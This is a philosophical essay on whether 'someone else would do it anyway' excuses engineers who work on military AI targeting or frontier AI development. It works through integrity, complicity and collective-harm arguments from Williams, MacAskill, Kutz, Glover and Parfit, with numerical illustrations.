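# "If I don't, someone else will": replaceability and work at firms doing harmful AI work

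## The argument that someone else will do the work

The replaceability argument is that taking a harmful job does little or no harm because someone else would otherwise do the same work. Politicians commonly use a version of it to defend arms sales, and philosophers have tested it on the cases of oil engineers and weapons chemists. AI workers now apply it to military contracts, and safety researchers use it when deciding whether to join the companies that build the most powerful models.

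Suppose a company offers an engineer, Ruth, a post on a military AI project. She would adapt a model to sort drone footage and suggest targets to officers. Such a job is easy to imagine: in May 2026 the US War Department announced agreements with eight companies, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among them, to run their AI on its classified networks. Ruth thinks the system will get civilians killed. She also thinks that if she says no, the recruiter will ring the next name on the list before lunch. Her reasoning goes like this:

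1. If Ruth refuses, the company will fill the post.
2. Whoever fills it will do at least as much harm there as Ruth would.
3. Only the difference a person makes counts morally.
4. So it is not wrong for Ruth to take the post.

The person in premise 2 is the replacement worker, the one who would hold the job if Ruth refused it. The difference in premise 3 is her counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would happen if she refused it.

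The argument has a small gap even if every premise is accepted. Premise 2 compares Ruth only with the person who would otherwise have the post, but premise 3 requires comparing everything that follows from her choice. If she takes the post, she isn't doing something better elsewhere, and the person who would have had it takes another job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, traced this as a chain in which each replacement leads to another. An engineer who leaves hospital software for targeting software may make the world worse even if the targeting project turns out just as it would have without her.

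### What the companies do, and why some people object

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, develop the most capable AI models. Their staff train general-purpose models, test them, sell access to them and adapt them for customers, including governments. Capabilities work makes models more powerful, and safety work is meant to make them less dangerous. One project can do both. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic tries to train into its model Claude, and the same training is meant to make Claude both safe and "exceptionally helpful". The document also says that commercial success pays for more research on frontier models.

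People who think capabilities work is harmful mostly fear that developers will lose control of what they build. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over what he saw as a reckless race with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him about the danger but did not resign. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. The worry extends beyond a few dissenters. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the means of slowing development if necessary.

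Objections to military work are usually about the present. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the US and Israel. She told Biddle that she could not help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war" (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). She had first worked there on software for routing power through electrical grids. Her case makes it harder to say what "the same work" is, since someone whose desk job harms nobody directly can still object to it because of what the employer does with its technology elsewhere.

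Many people don't think this work is harmful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and argues that not building it either deprives humanity of such benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. He also wants capabilities to advance more slowly, so one can support the work and still think it is moving too fast. The War Department calls American leadership in AI "indispensable to national security". Some defenders of military AI go further and promise more precise and humane wars. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, heard this from a panel of experts and found it a peculiar way to justify weapons that the same panel expected to be incredibly lethal. If the defenders are right, Ruth can take the job because the work is good, and she doesn't need to argue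 that someone else would do it anyway.

If someone else would do the harm anyway, they would do the good too, so an engineer cannot consistently take full credit for the soldiers her system protects while attributing the civilians it kills to her hypothetical replacement. The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped bring the replaceability argument into career advice, first applied it to good works. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013) gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week and whose replacement would have saved nine, so that she makes a difference of one.

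### The premises one at a time

Premise 1 is a prediction about hiring, and evidence about applicants, vacancies and wages can confirm it or sink it. MacAskill thinks it usually holds. Well-paid but controversial careers attract more applicants than there are posts, so if his imagined graduate turns down a job as a petrochemical engineer, somebody else takes it. (His larger point was that she might do most good by taking the job and giving much of her pay to charity, and he did not extend this to what he called reprehensible careers, such as contract killing.)

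The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once promoted the same reasoning and later backed away from it. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, it warned that employers often cannot find a suitable substitute for a skilled worker, so the post stays empty. It apologised for having sometimes presented the idea too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs.

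Maurice Chiodo, who teaches ethics to mathematicians at Cambridge, thinks the argument should say only that someone else *might* do the work. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) argues that few people have the training for advanced technical work, and that a new team struggles to take over a project when nobody from the old one is there to explain it. A refusal that delays the work long enough can also do as much as one that ends it, because a software exploit may work only for a limited time and a new government may lose interest in a surveillance programme. Chiodo adds that the usual excuse can be turned round, without changing its logic, into "if no one else does it, you will", which sounds absurd when the task is building a nuclear bomb. The rewording exposes the assumption that somebody is certain to do the job, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false, and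 a recruiter with forty applications has decent grounds for making it.

How many people would agree to do the work depends on the task. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. Of those who opposed the weapons work, less than 1% said they would do nothing if their own organisation took it up. These answers are old, and they are only what people said they would do. Even if all of the 58% refused, a company with one position to fill would need only one person from the other 42%. When one person refuses, other workers may also make up only part of the lost labour. The replacement rate is the share of that labour they end up supplying.

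Premise 2 can fail even if the company fills the post immediately. As 80,000 Hours points out, the person who gets the offer is normally the top candidate, and may well be much better at the job than the runner-up. That is good at a charity, but on a targeting system it means Ruth would probably get the system working sooner, and on more targets, than the runner-up would. The company's choice of Ruth is therefore some evidence against premise 2. Her conscience could have the opposite effect, since she might insist on tests that a keener colleague would skip. Which of the two matters more will vary from case to case. The best evidence is what people with different temperaments delayed or stopped in similar posts, and whether managers listened to them.

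Premise 3 is a moral claim, so hiring data is not evidence for or against it. 80,000 Hours gives a counterexample that most people find convincing: if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (*Foundation Models*, 2021), a long survey of the large general-purpose models on which companies build other systems, makes a related reply to developers who say that others would build a bad model anyway. It argues that who builds the model still matters, because people have reasons not to make what they cannot endorse. This idea comes from Bernard Williams, who imagined a chemist, George, deciding whether to take a weapons job that would otherwise go to a more zealous man.

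MacAskill has an answer for at least some cases. Carbon emissions harm everyone slightly, so if the oil engineer emits no more than her replacement would, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and if she emits less, everybody gains a little. That seems right about carbon, but it fits Ruth's job less well, because a targeting system harms particular people, and a differently built system may kill different ones. If ten people die under her version and twelve would have died under her replacement's, some of the ten might have lived had the replacement built it.

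### The weak version and the strong version

The weak version of "someone else will do it" is that refusing the job changes nothing. The strong version is that the replacement would be worse, so taking the job leads to less harm than refusing it, or even to some good.

Suppose Ruth would do 10 units of harm in the post. In the weak version of the argument, her replacement would also do 10, so her counterfactual impact is zero. In the strong version, the replacement would do 12, so the world is 2 units better off with Ruth in the post. Both calculations assume that the company is certain to fill the post. If it might not, the expected harm if she refuses is the harm a replacement would do multiplied by the chance that the company hires one.

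| Replacement's harm | Chance the company fills the post | Expected harm if Ruth refuses | Harm if Ruth accepts | Difference Ruth makes by accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 100% | 12 | 10 | 2 less |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 | 5 more |
| 12 | 80% | 9.6 | 10 | 0.4 more |

The last row is the most worrying because Ruth may be right that her replacement would be worse, and right that the company will probably find one, and still do more harm by accepting the job. With these numbers she breaks even only if the chance of a replacement is 10 in 12, or about 83%. Delay has the same effect. If a five-year project does its harm evenly over time and the replacement is certain to come but arrives a year late, the 12 units again shrink to 9.6. Much loose talk about replaceability supports only a case like the third row, where half the harm would happen anyway and the other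 half happens only if the person takes the job.

The weak version requires nothing of Ruth once she has the job, but it also gives her no reason to want it. If her choice makes no difference to the harm, her reasons are the salary and the interesting problems. The strong version gives her a reason, but combined with premise 3 that reason may be too strong. If only differences count and Ruth's presence prevents 2 units of harm, then, other things equal, turning the job down is the worse act. The strong version also depends on how she behaves. The figure of 10 is a forecast of her own conduct, and if two years of deadlines turn her into an engineer who does 12, only the weak version applies.

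### The worker, the firm and the country

Ruth compares herself with another engineer. Her employer may reason in the same way that a less careful company would take the contract, and her government may reason that a rival state will build the weapon. These three arguments use nearly the same wording, so people can easily shift from one to another without noticing.

Frontier AI companies tend to use the strong version. Askell and colleagues describe Anthropic's strategy as a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Amodei (2026) gives the reasoning for this bet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that where many actors can build powerful AI, the risks depend on how they do so, including what safeguards they add and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong.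 The AI researcher David Krueger was less charitable in his testimony to Canadian MPs (openparliament.ca), listing "If we don't do it, somebody else will" among the companies' motives, alongside the desire to make a lot of money.

Axios quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applying the argument to countries: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Governments that sell weapons to oppressive regimes use a version of it, that the victims are no worse off than they would have been without the sale. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* and holds that it will often fail to justify the sale.

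Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because showing that a firm is replaceable doesn't show that its workers are. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), the War Department says it wants to avoid depending on any one AI vendor, and it signed its agreements after a deal with Anthropic fell through. A company that pulls out of such an arrangement is probably replaceable, but Ruth might not be. If all the vendors recruit from the same small pool of engineers, the department can easily switch companies while each company struggles to fill a job. Ruth's employer might instead be able to replace her in a week but be the only firm able to do the project. In that case, her refusal would change little, while the company's would change a great deal.

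A large company also has some influence over whether the claim is true. *Foundation Models* points out that the first company to build an ethically dubious model makes it easier for others to follow and puts those that hold back at a disadvantage, so the firm that says "others will" may be part of the reason they do. Governments have even more influence. Krueger told the MPs that if nobody could get the huge stocks of chips the work requires, the race would not continue at anything like its present pace. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic thinks a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop together and check on one another, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". That is a serious obstacle, but Katja Grace, writing as worldspiritsockpuppet in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the number of people building AI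 fast does not show that going fast is each one's best move, or that nobody could persuade the others to slow down.

The step from country to worker is the weakest. In an arms sale, if one state declines an order, another may fill it, so the second seller replaces the first. A rival state's own weapons programme is different. Suppose that Bessent is right and China will not pause. Chinese engineers will then build their targeting system whether or not Ruth signs her contract, and if she signs, the world will have two such systems, with neither replacing the other. The second system may deter the use of the first, and that may justify the civilian deaths Ruth expects it to cause, but then she is claiming that the work is necessary and has to defend it on that basis.

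## Integrity and complicity when the harm would happen anyway

Ruth's third premise was that only the difference a person makes counts morally. Utilitarians accept something close to it, since they judge an act by how much well-being results. In *Utilitarianism for and against*, Williams (1973) invented two cases, including the one about George and his weapons job, to show what this way of thinking leaves out.

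### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support them, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will still be there without George, and that the job will go to a contemporary of his who has no scruples and will push the research forward faster. He admits that this man's zeal alarms him, which is partly why he is making the offer. George therefore faces the strong version of the replaceability argument, with the facts about his replacement taken as given.

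Jim is a botanist who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, picked at random, as a warning to protesters. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one villager himself. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept.

According to Williams, a utilitarian will tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and will think both answers obvious. Both answers rest on a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which says that if I know a worse outcome will follow unless I act, and I choose not to act, I am responsible for that outcome. The doctrine applies even when the outcome comes about through somebody else's decision. Williams thinks the other person's decision should matter. Jim's refusal doesn't make Pedro shoot, and a captain who told Jim "you leave me with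 no alternative" would be lying.

Williams ties integrity to a person's commitments, the projects and causes around which they build a life. Opposing chemical weapons might be one of George's. The utilitarian counts it as one satisfaction among everybody's and, after adding them up, tells George to set it aside. Williams calls that demand absurd because it turns George into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and whatever decision comes out best. His objection does not rest on how awful George would feel in the laboratory, since if taking the job were right, a utilitarian could fairly call the guilt irrational and give it little or no weight.

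Williams does not hold that integrity always outweighs consequences, or that the difference a person makes is irrelevant. In George's case, he says it is "not hard to see" that the utilitarian answer is wrong. In Jim's case, he thinks the utilitarian is probably right, though he denies that one can find this out by asking only the utilitarian's questions.

He says little about why the cases differ. One suggestion is that an objection to killing people may largely be an objection to their being dead, in which case Jim would be acting on it by shooting one villager to save nineteen. Another is that Jim's villagers are real and standing in front of him, while the people at risk in other cases may be hypothetical, in the future or far away. It also seems to matter that Jim's act takes a minute and saves nineteen lives, whereas George would give years of work to slow a research programme by some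 unknown amount. Ruth's case is somewhere between the two, since the people her system may kill are far away but alive now. Refusing the post would be hard to defend if she somehow knew that nineteen of every twenty would survive because she took it, but if she knows only that the next candidate is keener, her case is much more like George's.

Integrity has limits as an objection to harmful work. It protects commitments because they are deep, whether or not they are good, and the zealous rival may be just as devoted to his weapons as George is to abolishing them. It also gives a reason to refuse the work only to people who have such a commitment.

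### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill assumes for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but argues that most graduates are not in George's position. His claim is about what someone has most altruistic reason to do, which may be more than duty requires. His example is again the graduate who might give away much of her pay, whom he calls Sophie.

He starts with Sophie, the petrochemical engineer. He thinks the people most threatened by climate change, if well informed, would all say she should take the post, because her donations might help them and they would run "no risk of being made worse off". That would make her like Jim, whose villagers beg him to accept, and unlike a surgeon who kills one patient to give the organs to five others. The "no risk" claim is the weak point because it holds only if the company is certain to find someone else and Sophie is no better than that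 person at extracting oil.

The next step begins with a concession. A financial trader who speculates on wheat will choose different trades from her replacement, and so will hurt different people. Some of them would have been fine if she had stayed away, and they have no reason to ask her to take the job. MacAskill accepts that this case is not like Jim's. He relies instead on the distinction between harm that a person intends and harm that she merely foresees, and he divides the cases in two:

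- If the trader does less harm than her replacement would, she resembles a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one.
- If she does as much harm or more, she resembles a pilot who bombs a munitions factory knowing that civilians will die. Only a much greater good could justify that, and killing 100 civilians to save 101 would not be enough.

The second case is a serious problem for the weak version. According to MacAskill, someone who does as much harm as her replacement would, but to different people, is "causing a harm that wouldn't have happened anyway". She needs large donations or some other great benefit to make up for that harm, and Ruth plans to keep her salary rather than donate it.

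He may have conceded too much about the strong version, though. Suppose the ten deaths under Ruth's system, or the twelve under her replacement's, would occur in a district of 1,000 people, where nobody can tell in advance who will die. Each resident then has a 1% chance of dying if she takes the job and a 1.2% chance if her replacement does. All of them have reason to want her to take it, even though some of the ten would have survived under the other system. But if the company might not fill the post without her, the earlier calculation applies, and if the chance of its being filled is 80%, they should all ask her to turn the job down.

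The appeal to intention is also weaker for weapons than for wheat trading. The wheat trader would be happy to make the same money with nobody going hungry, but a targeting system is meant to get the people it selects killed, so only the deaths of bystanders are a side effect. If the war is unjust, or the system selects the wrong people, the distinction between intended harm and side effects does little to excuse those who build it.

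MacAskill then offers Oskar Schindler as a test for anyone who thinks it immoral to work for an immoral organisation. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them inefficiently, and spent the money on buying the lives of 1,200 Jews. MacAskill thinks his opponents will find it extremely difficult to explain why Schindler acted well. It doesn't seem that difficult, because Schindler undermined the work and did so to save particular people he was able to save. Most people who say their replacement would be worse intend to do the work properly, whereas an engineer following Schindler's example would have to build a bad targeting system on purpose and still keep her job.

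MacAskill responds to the objection from integrity that many graduates have no deep commitment against oil or finance, and some are still working out what their commitments are, so these careers don't violate any commitment of theirs. That is true, but it answers only the objection from integrity. A chemist who has never thought about nerve gas betrays no commitment by making it, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the people it kills.

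MacAskill's other point is that a commitment can rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner may loathe oil companies because she cares about people and the environment. If she could do more for both by working at an oil company and giving her salary away, then integrity requires her to get over the loathing. His example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working at a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving, and he is probably right. But Engels wanted to end capitalism, and that aim didn't obviously require him to keep out of business in the meantime. George, by contrast, may be committed to not making chemical weapons himself, as well as to there being fewer of them. MacAskill's argument works only if the first commitment is just a means to the second, and a person who holds it for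 its own sake hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Contributing to a harm that is certain

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out or that would happen anyway. Unlike integrity, it does not depend on whether the worker has a deep commitment against the job.

Ruth's colleague Owen does safety work, testing whether the company's general-purpose model deceives its users. He does not work on the military contract, but Ruth's system runs on the model he tests, and the sales team shows his results to the War Department. Suppose the strikes are wrong and would go ahead without Ruth or Owen.

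The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz developed his view partly by considering the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine describes the case as one in which 1,000 planes carried 8,000 crewmen, and just as many people would have died if 999 planes had flown. Each man could truthfully say that he had made no difference, though Jonathan Glover and Derek Parfit wrote about whether such acts really make no difference. Kutz answers that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2018).

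Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, applied this to US government lawyers whose memoranda gave legal cover for torturing prisoners after the attacks of September 2001. He thought many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused to sign. He still considered them complicit because they had knowingly given help of a kind that could have made a difference, like someone who hands a killer a second rifle in case the first jams.

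On this account Ruth is plainly complicit, because she knows what the system is for and is helping to build it, even if many others would take the job. Owen intends to take part in testing a model, and perhaps in running a company, but it isn't clear that he is intentionally taking part in air strikes. Lawson (2013) would extend Kutz's principle to everyone who participates knowingly, which would seem to include Owen once he reads about the contract. It might also include the company's accountants and cooks. In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer proposes that a person can be complicit because a professional role depends on the principles that make up the organisation. It might then matter whether Owen's job is to stop the company releasing bad models or to reassure its customers.

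Jensen (2020) objects that an intention to participate is not enough for liability if it has no causal effect. That is a serious problem for Kutz's account of people whose help turned out to be useless, but Ruth's help is useful because her code sorts the footage. Her replacement never writes any of that code, just as a back-up assassin never fires if the first one hits. In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) uses a vote to show that contributing to an outcome is different from making a difference to it. If a measure needs three votes and four people support it, each supporter can say that it would have passed anyway, yet it passed because of their votes.

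John Gardner thought that complicity always requires a causal contribution, but that this requirement doesn't excuse people who say someone else would have done the same. In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) considers an arms dealer who offers that defence. The total quantity of arms sold may be the same with or without him. But he has added his own sales and prevented those his competitors would have made, and he can't treat these as cancelling out, because his own sales are the ones he has to justify. He may cite the sales he prevented only if preventing them was his reason for selling, and usually his reason was money.

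Kutz replies that this sort of adding and subtracting is too easy. If I lend a murderer a red shirt to replace his green one, I have removed a murder in green and added a murder in red, but I haven't helped to kill anyone. He is right about the shirt, but Ruth's code is much more like the gun. A more troubling objection is to the role Gardner gives motives. Two engineers might do identical work with identical results, one for the salary and the other to keep a zealot out, and Gardner would let only the second use the zealot as a justification. One may well think that their motives matter to how we judge the engineers, but not to whether the work was permissible.

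His condition is still useful because people can check whether they meet it. If Ruth wouldn't resign on learning that her replacement would be just as careful as she is, then keeping out someone worse isn't why she is there. Owen may find the condition easier to meet, since his job is meant to prevent harm. But he could be sincere and still be wrong about how much harm his tests prevent, or how much they help sales.

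Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. They define it, in their own précis of the book (2017), as "a secondary contribution of a causal (or potentially causal) sort" to someone else's wrong. The contributor must act voluntarily and must know, or be in a position to know, both that the main act is wrong and that she is helping. She then has a case to answer, though as Katz points out, helping may still turn out to be right, all things considered. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for how blameworthy she is, which with shorter labels reads:

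Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is her responsibility for contributing, which depends on how free and how well informed she was. B is the badness of the main wrong, C is the extent of her contribution, and S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint has an R of zero and so deserves no blame. Someone who shares none of the wrongdoer's aims can still deserve a lot of blame, through the first term.

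Replaceability affects C through one of its ingredients, which Lepora and Goodin call centrality. A person's centrality is the proportion of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by their probability, in which her help is necessary. If the company has an 80% chance of replacing Ruth, her help is necessary in about 20% of them. This reduces her blame but does not remove it, which is roughly what many people would say about her. If a replacement is certain, her centrality is zero, and the first term depends on other ingredients of C, such as how close her work is to the killing and whether anyone can reverse its effects. The formula is therefore least firm in the case for which people invoke the replaceability argument, although Lepora and Goodin could reply that hardly any replacement is certain.

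They also distinguish people who make a plan from people who carry it out. One scientist working on a nuclear bomb may have helped to plan the project, while another does assigned technical work for the pay. Both are complicit, but in very different roles. Ruth is probably more like the second, unless she helps to decide what counts as a target. Owen is even further removed from the harm, because many decisions separate a test for deception from a missile, and he may share none of the War Department's purposes. His score should be low. The formula doesn't count any good his tests do, so he would have to weigh that separately against the small amount of blame.

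### Clean hands

People who turn down such jobs can be accused of caring more about their own moral purity than about what happens to anyone else. In George's case, refusing the job keeps his conscience clear but leaves his children worse off and speeds up the research.

Williams calls this the charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness". He points out that it treats a person's reluctance as merely an unpleasant feeling, which would count for almost nothing against nineteen lives. But George is reluctant because he thinks the work is wrong. Someone who calls him squeamish has not shown that he is mistaken, only asked him to look at his own convictions as a utilitarian would. Williams's answer is fair, but it doesn't address the critic's concern, which is for the people the weapons would kill.

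A better reply is that Ruth refuses because the system would wrongfully kill people, and she owes it to those people not to help. That reason is no more self-regarding than keeping a promise to a friend. Gardner observes that only I can keep my promise, although everyone may have just as much reason as I do to want it kept. Similarly, only Ruth can withhold her own help, and she can see this without thinking that the wrongs she commits matter more than those other people commit.

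This reply is decisive against the weak version. If the harm will be the same either way, Ruth's refusal does not make the people in the strike zone worse off, so nobody can accuse her of sacrificing them to her conscience. The reply can backfire against the strong version, because if those people would be safer with Ruth in the post, concern for them is a reason to take it. Williams says that the villagers "quite properly, have no interest" in Jim's integrity, and people under Ruth's drones would have no more interest in hers. She could still say that there are things one must not do to people even for their own benefit. More often, she will be able to say that nobody has given her good evidence that they would be safer.

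### The hit man's vacancy

Suppose a gang of contract killers has an opening. It always fills its openings, and the victims die on the same day whoever gets the job. A gentle, generous man applies, meaning to give most of his fees to a children's hospital. If only the difference he makes matters, he should take the job, and his donations strengthen the case for taking it.

Almost nobody accepts this. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi says that a career as a professional assassin is wrong in itself, and so are certain jobs in otherwise respectable careers, such as keeping the Mafia's books or developing ever deadlier germs for warfare. Anyone who keeps premise 3 therefore has to say which jobs it applies to.

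MacAskill tries to do so by separating "controversial" careers, such as those in oil, arms and some kinds of finance, from "reprehensible" ones, such as those of hit men, concentration camp guards and child traffickers. He gives two practical reasons against reprehensible careers: a morally sensitive person could hardly bring himself to do the work, and a philanthropic hit man would give philanthropy a bad name. He adds that moral reasons that don't depend on consequences are typically much stronger against these careers.

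The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* objects that the practical reasons aren't enough to rule out harmful work. People who think well of themselves have done appalling things. Pablo Escobar built houses and schools, and some drug dealers are more popular where they live than bankers. Without an independent moral criterion, it argues, the replaceability argument has "no moral limit to what it can justify".

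In a comment on the same piece, Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights, while controversial ones do harm indirectly, in ways that one might better blame on the system as a whole. This criterion is more promising than either practical reason, and it explains why the oil engineer seems so different from the hit man. The reply was another case, in which ten hit men each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill, but the doses together kill him. All ten men are still in a reprehensible trade, so dividing a killing among a team does not make it an indirect harm.

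This raises a difficulty for Ruth, who is one of a team. She has more in common with the poisoners than with the oil engineer if the strikes violate people's rights, but not if they are lawful acts in a just war.

The hit man is a much weaker objection to the strong version. Suppose the gang gives its new recruit a list of ten people to kill, and one applicant plans to let two of them escape, while anyone else would kill all ten. Nobody on the list is worse off if he gets the job, and before they know which two he will spare, all ten have reason to want him to get it. Many people will still recoil, but it is no longer obvious that he would be doing wrong, just as it isn't obvious in Jim's case. The big difference is that Jim can see the firing squad, so he knows what will happen if he refuses, whereas the applicant is guessing about a stranger who might have lost his nerve and let three go.

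## When every worker reasons that someone else will do it

Ruth thinks refusing the post would be pointless because the next person on the list would take it, and every other candidate thinks the same about her. Each may be right, given what the others will do. But if they all act on that belief, the company ends up with a team of people who wish the system didn't exist, even though it would have no team if they all refused.

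### How many refusals leave a post empty

Suppose N qualified people want k posts. The company can fill every post as long as at least k of them are willing to work there, so it takes N − k + 1 refusals to leave one post empty. If 100 people compete for 10 posts, the company can still fill them all after 90 refusals, and the 91st leaves one empty. If only 12 people compete for them, it takes 3 refusals. In both cases, each further refusal empties another post, and all ten are empty only if everyone refuses.

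Widespread disapproval may therefore have no effect. The 58% of machine-learning researchers who strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons, for instance, would fall far short of the 91% needed in the crowded field.

A person is pivotal if her own choice decides whether an outcome occurs. Ruth is pivotal over a post if at least N − k of the other candidates refuse, because the company then has nobody left to cover for her. If the others decide independently and are all equally likely to refuse, her chances of being pivotal are:

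| Chance that each other candidate refuses | 12 candidates for 10 posts | 100 candidates for 10 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 30% | practically 0 |
| 20% | 68% | practically 0 |
| 80% | almost 100% | 0.3% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 46% |

With two spare candidates, Ruth has a real chance of making a difference if a few of the others have scruples, but with ninety spare she has almost none until nearly everyone is refusing. Real candidates read the same news and talk to one another, so their refusals tend to come in clumps rather than independently. This improves her chance when there are many spare candidates, because only a mass refusal would matter, and can reduce it when there are few, because two stray refusals would have been enough.

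### The bandits' beans and Parfit's groups

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover published *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation, Glover 2003). He starts with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist wishes his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that if this excuse works, almost every wicked act has a similar one, since somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer.

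His most famous example concerns a slightly different excuse, that one person's share of the harm is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits descend on a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they plan to do it again but begin to have moral doubts, until one of them finds a way round these. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice one missing, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, yet no bandit has done anything that any villager could notice. Glover's answer is the principle of divisibility: where harm comes in degrees, and a hundred acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of that harm rather than none.

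The bean example doesn't settle Ruth's case, and Glover doesn't use it to settle the scientist's. A bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans in the village, but if Ruth stays at home, someone else will do her work. Glover applies divisibility to harms such as running a heater during a power shortage, where each person makes things very slightly worse. He thinks an election is different, because a vote that doesn't change who wins contributes no fraction of the victory.

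Glover answers the weapons scientist who says someone else would take the job by pointing to side effects. The scientist could look for more useful research, while the people he would beat to the job may not care whether their work is useful. If he refuses on principle, he does a little to discredit the field among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he has to deceive people constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover admits that other considerations can outweigh these effects, so an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may do best, on balance, to take the job.

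Glover, drawing on David Lyons, doubts that it helps to ask the scientist what would happen if everyone did the same, though many people would rather ask that. "The same" has to mean taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. The more of the facts the description includes, the closer the answer comes to what would happen if *he* did it.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) rejects the idea that each member of a group gets an equal share of the credit or blame for what the group does. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. I am one of the four, and a fifth person is standing by. On the equal-share view, I save twenty-five lives if I stay, which is more than the ten I could save elsewhere. But if I leave to save those ten, the fifth person takes my place and everyone lives, so I should leave.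 This is replaceability reasoning applied to good work, and Parfit accepts it.

Parfit doesn't think people who do harm together are excused because no one of them makes a difference. If X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, then neither makes a difference given what the other does. It would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit's principle, which he labels C7, is that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

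X and Y both fire, though, whereas Ruth's rival does nothing once she has taken the post. Parfit defines the group that did the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. With 12 candidates for 10 posts, all 12 would have to refuse to keep every post empty. His test therefore seems to include the two candidates who were not hired, merely because they were willing to do the work. They may share some guilt for their willingness, but it is odd to say that they harmed anyone.

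In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Julia Nefsky asks a more basic question about C7. If my act makes no difference to the harm, why does it belong to the set of acts that does the harm? Parfit tried to answer with further principles about group membership, but according to Nefsky, he conceded in 1986 that they excluded the acts he had meant them to include.

### A small chance of a large effect

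Another reply evaluates individual acts by multiplying the chance that an act is pivotal by the harm it would then avert. Suppose one engineer's work does 10 units of harm, Ruth is one of 12 candidates, and each of the others has a 10% chance of refusing. Her refusal averts about 3 units on average, though it will probably avert none.

Parfit used this reasoning to defend voting. A voter in a large swing state might have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, but the result affects two hundred million people, so a small average benefit to each can justify the trouble of voting. He also imagined nuclear engineers who ignored every one-in-a-million risk. With many reactors, each with many parts that could fail on any day, a catastrophe would come fairly soon.

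Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives the fullest defence of this reply. In Kagan's example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the butcher to order another crate, and then 25 more chickens suffer. On average, then, a purchase causes one chicken's worth of suffering. More generally, if n acts together do harm B and good g, the expected harm of one act is B/n and its expected good is g/n. So if the harm outweighs the good for the group, the expected harm also outweighs the expected good for each member.

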